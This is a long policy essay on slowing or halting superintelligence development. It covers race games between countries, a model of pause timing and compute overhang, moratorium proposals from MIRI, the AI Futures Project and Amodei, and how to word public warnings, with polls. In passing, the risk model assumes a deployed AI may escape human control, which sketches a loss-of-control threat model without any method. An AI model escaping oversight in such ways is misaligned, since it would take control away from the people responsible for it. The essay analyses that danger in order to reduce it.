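The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom's claim is more limited. In his preface to the online version, he explains that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk and may never return to it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse the focus on existing people "all-things-considered". The paper is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 10 percent risk is enough to justify slowing or stopping, but it does not show that humanity should hurry.

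### The race as a game

Even if everyone would gain from a delay, each country may have a reason to carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a game in which two countries each choose to race or pause. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

A country gets 1 point if it builds superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the advantage of winning. If people lose control, both countries get −C, whoever was first. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A winner that paused has none. If s is the chance that a country keeps control should it win (0.85 or 1), the expected payoff of country i against country j is

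P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) between two equally capable countries, a country that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time if technological uncertainty is low.

| Cost of losing control, C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
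| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

In the top row, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Critics of a moratorium usually have this situation in mind. In the middle row, a country prefers to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race otherwise, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome. In the bottom row, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races. The best strategy changes at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

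When one country is well ahead, the two may choose differently. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy, it should pause at any C above about 1.4, while its rival should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, a responsible leader would pause while a less cautious rival kept racing, which would give the rival its best chance to catch up.

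In the game, self-interest can favour a moratorium, and extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But a government also has to believe in the risk. If it thought racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, with the same gain in speed, it would agree to a mutual pause only if it considered extinction more than about 6.8 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel et al. argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. None of this shows how a government would weigh the danger against a military advantage.

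A more serious weakness is that the game treats a mutual pause as a slower race, which one country still wins with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might produce no superintelligence for decades, or end with the risk only partly reduced. The game also has just two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

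How long a country could pause alone depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei thinks that this lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He supports strict export controls on AI chips. These might prolong the lead, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

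The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about an agreement. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks sceptics wrongly assume the danger will always look as abstract as it does today. If progress is gradual, governments will see what existing systems can do and will not need to extrapolate. But he thinks an immediate deal on AI that improves itself may be harder to reach than a deal not to build superintelligence, and may also be needed sooner.

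### When computing power builds up during a pause

Critics of a pause often warn of an *overhang*. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests this worry in a mathematical model. The model covers 18 months of development at full speed, from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project. They are judgements rather than measurements, and they include a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control if nobody slows down.

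In the model, danger builds up every month a capable AI is in use, because it has more chances to escape. Each advance to a stronger AI also adds danger. A pause stops the advances but leaves the existing AI in use.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing and companies stop improving their AI for 12 months at the start. Their computing power doubles every six months, so they have four times as much when they resume. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it is twice what it was. The companies then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels than they would have without the pause, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

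A 12-month pause that starts later leaves a more dangerous AI in use while it lasts. If the pause starts at month 12.8, the extra danger during the pause equals the danger avoided afterwards. If it starts any later, it raises the overall risk.

In this model, the accumulated computing power makes a pause safer, and late pauses are harmful for another reason. This result depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the danger per month but halves the time spent advancing, so the total danger from advancing stays the same. If doubling the speed made each month four times as dangerous, the total would double, and the critics could be right about overhang. That seems quite possible, because people who have half as long to notice a fault may miss more than half of them. Gan acknowledges that a faster catch-up might add risk in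 this way.

The model also assumes that companies buy as many chips during a pause as they would without one. Investors might not pay for chips that nobody could use for training, which would slow the catch-up.

Slowing down can be worse than a pause if safety research does not work. In one example, a rule cuts the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 to 7.7 percent. Development takes 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous systems are in use for longer.

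A 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, the freed computing power goes to safety, and companies afterwards return to the original pace rather than rushing to catch up. Waiting for a better moment, as Bostrom advises, helps only if research on stronger systems is much more productive and early lessons go out of date. Even when Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, starting the pause at month 9.2 leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting it immediately. The case for delay therefore depends mainly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

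### Four proposals

The best-known proposals differ in what would trigger them, what they would restrict, how compliance would be checked and how long they would last. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for MIRI, from November 2025, is the strictest. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and require countries to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips to sites that inspectors can monitor.

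The AI Futures Project published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its proposals of the following month are for the United States alone, and Gan describes the four options in them:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a time and use their computing power to serve customers.
- They must spend minimum shares of it on customers and on published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
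- They may use only older models for AI research, for example models from nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at 1 percent a month.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, but sets no date or threshold for using them.

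Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working within companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What it restricts | How to check | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
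| MIRI's draft agreement | An agreement led by the United States and China | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Tracking chips and inspecting how owners use them | Until development is safe, possibly decades |
| AI Futures Project's domestic options | A government order, or too high a monthly risk | Capability research at American frontier companies | Outside assessors and records of how companies use computing power | About a year of delay; the July plan runs to 2040 |
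| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Automated AI research | The letter asks for the tools to be developed | Not specified |
| Amodei's plan | Each new model that advances the frontier | Using that model to build the next one | Testing, audits and evaluators inside the company | 60 to 90 days per model |

The cap on monthly risk is attractive because it limits the danger itself, but there is no accepted way to estimate that danger. There may also be too little time to meet the cap. In Gan's scenario, the final system is about 57 times too dangerous for a cap of roughly this size. Even if all computing power went into safety research, making the system safe enough would take at least 17 months, or 34 if the research were half as productive as Gan assumes. A country that could delay by only a year would have 30 months.

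Anthropic has already begun a milder version of Amodei's plan. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Häggström thinks this is far from enough. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the lower speed to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop.

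Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once AI can fully improve itself. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In their response to his essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three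 days.

Both can be right, since a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for one company but barely slows the field if its rivals carry on. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well or others copy it. Amodei believes such copying happens and calls it a "Race to the Top". He reports that companies tend to adopt a safety practice once recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's position at the front also drives others to go faster, and that its best practices are still far from good enough.

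### Deciding what has to stop

A ban on building a "superintelligence" is hard to enforce because nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce one. A limit on computing operations is much easier to check, since large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable system. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run at the legal limit could do what once took 81 times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover machines that universities and small companies own.

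This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Research is harder to monitor, and it is not always clear which research is dangerous. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. If a rule reserved computing power for safety research, companies would have a strong incentive to describe such work as safety research. Amodei's waiting period has a similar problem, because an engineer who uses the new model to fix ordinary software may also speed up work on its successor.

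Imprecise rules can still be useful, as speed limits are even though they do not distinguish good drivers from bad ones. But if a mistake with AI could be fatal to humanity, a limit that catches most dangerous projects is much less reassuring than a speed limit that catches most dangerous drivers.

### Lost benefits

Amodei supports a slowdown although he has a personal reason to fear delay. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI and the least to lose. A healthy 25-year-old can expect to survive a ten-year wait for a cure for ageing, but many 85-year-olds would die before it arrived.

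Under a halt on frontier development, doctors and scientists would keep the AI they already use, and narrower systems could still help them find new drugs. People would lose only the extra progress from more capable systems. In Gan's model, under the most cautious policy that keeps both the risk cap and a one-year limit on delay, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get nothing for the first two and a half. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 75, even if safety research were about a third less productive than he assumes. If those figures were roughly right, most customers would surely accept the delay, though the choice would be harder if the initial risk were much lower.

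### Who would hold the power

Someone would have to enforce a worldwide halt. Bostrom fears that inspectors with authority over every large computer could be the start of a global police state, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. An exemption for national security might be worse, because it would move AI from companies to armed forces, which have less public oversight. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, which would happen soon because today's leads are short.

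These are strong reasons to limit what inspectors may do and to require countries to renew any ban at fixed dates, but weaker reasons to keep racing, because a race can also concentrate power. Ord expects that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the first company to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of ordinary progress. Inspectors who count chips would have much less power than the owner of the only superintelligence. Some critics would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents than create any such authority.

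Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. Courts could also strike down an agreement between AI companies to release no stronger model before a certain date.

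A company can still delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and companies may jointly ask the government for a law that binds all of them. Such a law would largely remove the problem, though critics could accuse the leading companies of writing rules to suit themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and wants people to be able to sue companies for harm they cause even when the companies comply with a federal law.

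## How bluntly to describe the danger

Governments are unlikely to halt frontier AI development, or even make companies wait 60 days between models, unless enough people take the danger seriously. People who already worry about the danger disagree about how to describe it to everyone else. Some think experts should say plainly that everyone could die. Others think such talk loses them credibility and allies or drives listeners to despair, so they prefer to stress uncertainty, nearer-term harms or practical requests.

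### The case for saying it outright

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI states its objective as "Shut it Down". Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, avoid seeming weird and save up credibility. MIRI rejected this advice, partly because many other organisations already follow it. It believes many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public. It also thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

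MIRI describes the danger bluntly mainly because it is asking for so much. Politicians usually compromise, and MIRI fears they would weaken a halt until it was useless. It expects them to pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

Soares makes a similar argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who sound ashamed of their fears lead listeners to dismiss those fears. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remark was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a much greater worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

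Soares also cites the reception of his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most AI researchers and elected officials they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. This suggests that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning, but it is weak evidence about how politicians will vote.

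### The case for restraint

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares thought the people who wrote it should have been much more explicit about extinction. Politicians were treating AI as an ordinary industry at risk of overregulation, and he finds it "fishy" to ask for annual reports if everyone might die.

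In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. He can't see who would have switched to supporting it, least of all the companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill. He is probably right about that bill, though Soares could still be right that legislators need to hear the real reason before they pass anything stronger. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

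Shlegeris also dislikes it when people treat a contested belief as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to object. Shlegeris would state his concerns plainly but make clear which are harder to accept. For example, it is easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than that it might want to take our stuff.

Soares agrees that nobody should condescend or pretend to be certain. He calls it cowardice to leave out what you believe, but not to speak gently. Another participant rejects the claim that everyone will die but agrees that people should state their real position without embarrassment. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to start with what you fear most or with what your listeners will most readily accept.

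### What each side assumes about its listeners

MIRI's "if and only if" rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that politicians who understand the danger will act, but a leader can believe the warning and still race. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President J. D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

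The other assumption is that only fear of extinction will produce strong laws. Yet in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because people feared a smaller and more immediate harm, radioactive fallout in their children's milk. But the countries moved their tests underground and the arms race continued, so MIRI has reason to fear that politicians will fix only the problem they have heard about.

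Saving up credibility for later also assumes that there will be time to use it and that trust earned on one subject will carry over to another. If an adviser talks about biased chatbots for five years and then says that AI may kill everyone, people may reasonably ask why she didn't mention it earlier.

Soares suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that others will react badly. He may be right, but someone who enjoys being blunt can likewise mistake that enjoyment for evidence that others will react well. His best evidence also comes from people who read a whole book or talked with him at length, while most voters will see only a headline. A national security official who plans for unlikely wars may react very differently from a parent who reads the same sentence on a phone.

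### Choosing the words

A speaker must first decide whether to talk about extinction or loss of control. MIRI says that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, talks instead about control, and finds it hard to imagine that humanity "can maintain control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A warning about loss of control is easier to defend than one about extinction, but listeners may imagine a faulty machine that someone soon repairs. A speaker who expects people to die should probably say so.

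Giving a probability can help, but Soares complains that experts get lost in arguments about whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent. They then sound unsure to an elected official, although they agree that the race is reckless. One sentence he recommends is "this is your most likely cause of death". Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for about a fifth of deaths there. If AI has a chance p of killing people before anything else does, an American's chance of dying of heart disease falls to about 0.2 × (1 − p). AI is the likelier cause if

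p > 0.2 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/6, or about 17 percent.

People who put the danger at 25 percent and people who put it at 90 percent can therefore both use Soares's sentence honestly. The table compares it with two other warnings, assuming that someone builds a superintelligence. The percentage is the speaker's estimate of the chance that, if this happens, AI will kill everyone in the listener's lifetime.

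| Warning | Speaker at 1% | Speaker at 25% | Speaker at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI might kill everyone | Honest | Honest | Honest, but too mild |
| AI is your most likely cause of death | False | Honest | Honest |
| If anyone builds it, everyone dies | False | False | Slightly overstated |

People with very different estimates of the danger can all say "might," so the word conveys little to a listener. Soares especially objects when people who think the danger is substantial say that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. Another participant in the discussion notes that people often hear such appeals and have learned to ignore them. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" avoids the vagueness of "might," but people who see a fair chance of survival can't endorse it. Listeners can also easily miss the "if" and hear a prophecy of unavoidable disaster, although Soares and Yudkowsky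 wrote the book to persuade people to prevent it.

A date makes a warning more urgent, as Coxon's "by the end of the decade" did when he resigned from Anthropic. Without one, a politician can easily leave the problem to a successor. But if a speaker gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade, and that estimate is right, the decade will most likely end without one and many people will remember a false alarm. If the catastrophe does happen, nobody will be left to give the speaker credit. A speaker can reduce this problem by predicting when something that should come earlier will happen, such as AI doing most AI research.

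Finally, a speaker can name one danger or several. In 2023 Bengio described several ways AI could become dangerous, including users giving it harmful goals and people specifying goals badly, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. A longer list gives more people a reason to care. Soares objects when people who mainly fear superintelligence talk about terrorists with bioweapons because it sounds more respectable. He thinks this wastes the listener's attention and can alienate people who agree about superintelligence but oppose rules on lesser harms. He suggests asking whether the speaker would still put bioweapons first if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. Some people would, and it isn't cowardly for them to do so now.

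### The 22-word statement of 2023

The best-known warning avoids most of these choices by giving no probability, date, cause or remedy. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..."

David Krueger had suggested limiting the statement to a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, head of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks and what to do about them. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Two months earlier, few people at the leading laboratories had signed the letter demanding a six-month pause.

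The *Statement on AI Risk* made its point largely through who signed it. In the preamble, the Center explained that people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. One reader of the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* later credited it with making extinction from AI an acceptable subject, and said they nearly always showed a selection from it when speaking to officials and business leaders.

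The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war put an unfamiliar danger beside two that governments already spend money on, and suggested that countries could cooperate on it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks points out that the world has worked together to reduce nuclear risks and that few people worried about pandemics before COVID-19. The statement compares priorities, so someone who thought extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war could still sign it. The press release's headline went further, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

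The comparison overlooks the fact that hardly anyone earns a living from work that makes a pandemic more likely, while some of the signatories ran companies that were racing to build more capable AI. They could sign without promising to change anything, which helps explain why so many important people did.

### "Doomer" and "superintelligence"

Hendrycks also wanted to correct the impression that there were only "a handful of doomers". "Doomer" is a poor label because it covers both Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, and someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. It also suggests resignation or a dislike of technology, but MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, once it knows how to do so safely, and thinks it would be tragic if that never happened.

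The term "superintelligence" causes a different problem. It suggests abundance to technological optimists and extinction to people like Yudkowsky, as Jason Blazakis explains in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has long used it as a brand.

President Trump then gave "super intelligence" a third meaning, as a new name for AI. He had said in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Industry and government leaders feared that a public backlash would slow AI down, and the new name was part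 of an effort to improve its image (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*).

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set. The term therefore applies even to a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, but Giella still gave the old one in early December.

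Calling existing AI "superintelligence" makes warnings easier to misunderstand. If a senator proposes to ban superintelligence, an opponent can accuse him of wanting to ban spam filters and medical software. If a researcher warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, a listener may answer that the government has used it for years without trouble. An official who wants to discuss the hypothetical system now has to explain what it is.

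The damage has probably been small so far. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent "super intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the old term, and even federal departments mix the two. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new one for models close to real superintelligence.

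### Warnings without a remedy

A warning can describe the danger clearly without giving people anything to do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that warnings like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure how to respond. When a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming "AI apocalypse", Forlini found no answer in Coxon's post, which didn't name a project to stop or a law to pass. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" and predicted that such vagueness would lead to "terrible policy".

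These critics fault Coxon for offering no remedy and for giving no documents or examples of negligence. Only the lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt a claim. An engineer who sees a crack in a dam should report it before knowing how to repair it. MIRI describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it", and by that standard experts should warn people of a danger even before they have a plan, so that others can start looking for one.

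But an honest warning may do little good, and frightened people may support the first measure anyone offers them. Coxon asked other AI researchers to consider calling for different conditions, though this didn't help Forlini's friend. Forlini herself thinks Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other insiders to speak, because they will feel less pressure to prove everything.

Asking for much less than the danger requires can also weaken a warning, as Soares thinks happened with SB 1047. MIRI tries to avoid this by asking governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development quickly. Politicians could support this without agreeing that a halt is necessary. It would still require difficult international negotiations, because a switch that worked in only one country would not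 stop development in the others. MIRI asks less of ordinary people, who can talk about the danger with friends and family and consider it when they vote.

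## How the public responds to warnings of extinction

Both MIRI and the people who advise it to be more diplomatic rely on guesses about how listeners will react. Researchers have tested a few of these guesses in experiments. Repeated polls of Americans show broad agreement that AI is dangerous, but few people treat the danger as a priority.

### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi divided 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States, into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group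 about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The headlines about existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The strongest sign of such a drop came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential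 ones, regardless of what they had read.

Participants also thought that existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they occurred. Extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation, so this makes little sense taken literally. People may give a high score to anything serious, or they may not really picture extinction when they read about it. If so, even a blunt warning may not convey what the speaker means.

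The experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about extinction and present harms at once. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

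### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The two men wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

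| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or because a confident speaker sways them more easily. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people. The averages are rough because people chose among seven ranges, and moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points.

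The comparison covers only 89 of the roughly 180 people present, all of whom had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Without a control group of similar people who heard a different lecture or none, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to give the answer the event seemed to call for. Everyone answered the second survey right after the event, so we also don't know whether the change lasted.

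### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls about AI can seem to contradict one another because they ask different things. The questions below come from several American polls:

- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June.
- The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers 3,008 registered voters, whom the magazine polled at about the same time.
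- SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News from October 2025.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned.
- Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what people say when they can name any problem they like.

| What people had to answer | Poll | Result |
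|---|---|---|
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | AI Policy Institute | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| What should American AI companies do? (four options) | Quinnipiac | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
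| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Yahoo/YouGov | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument | 27% likely |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | The Argument | 6% include AI |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% name computers or technology |

Many more people are concerned about extinction from AI than think it likely, which is reasonable, because people can worry about an improbable disaster. But survey questions about concern are also ambiguous. In 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Two people who think this equally unlikely may answer differently, one saying she is not concerned because she doesn't expect it to happen, and the other saying he is very concerned because it would be terrible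 if it did.

Some answers also suggest that people have not thought much about the subject. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 63 percent of respondents in the Yahoo poll thought AI would likely become too advanced for humans to control, while 61 percent thought it would likely never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent called both likely. An AI could escape control without being smarter than people, but probably few respondents had that in mind.

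Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on any AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Yet in the same survey, 82 percent wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they could control it.

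Advocates of a halt could cite the 82 or 63 percent, and opponents could cite the 21 percent. The standards in the question included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, so voters may have thought they could have safety without a ban. Advocates of a halt deny that they could, because they think nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. The survey included no question about which policy voters would choose if nobody knew how.

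Other polls also find more support for slowing down than for stopping. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, while 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that a majority thought "expert-level" AI should either never be developed or be developed only once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled.

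In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. A halt might reduce both dangers, but a campaign that warns only about rogue AI addresses the smaller group.

Concern about extinction is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. The parties still broadly agree on the remedy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted companies to wait until they could control smarter-than-human AI. That agreement may not last if people come to see the fear behind it as exclusively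 liberal.

### Why agreement may not become action

Agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds, and the pollster has already chosen the subject. But to change policy, people must think of AI without being asked and care about it more than about prices, health care or immigration.

So far, few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top issue. The Argument found that 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and that 25 percent thought so without putting AI among their top two issues. So only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Most of the 6 percent of voters who put AI in their top two don't seem to think it will end humanity. They may be worried about jobs or electricity bills.

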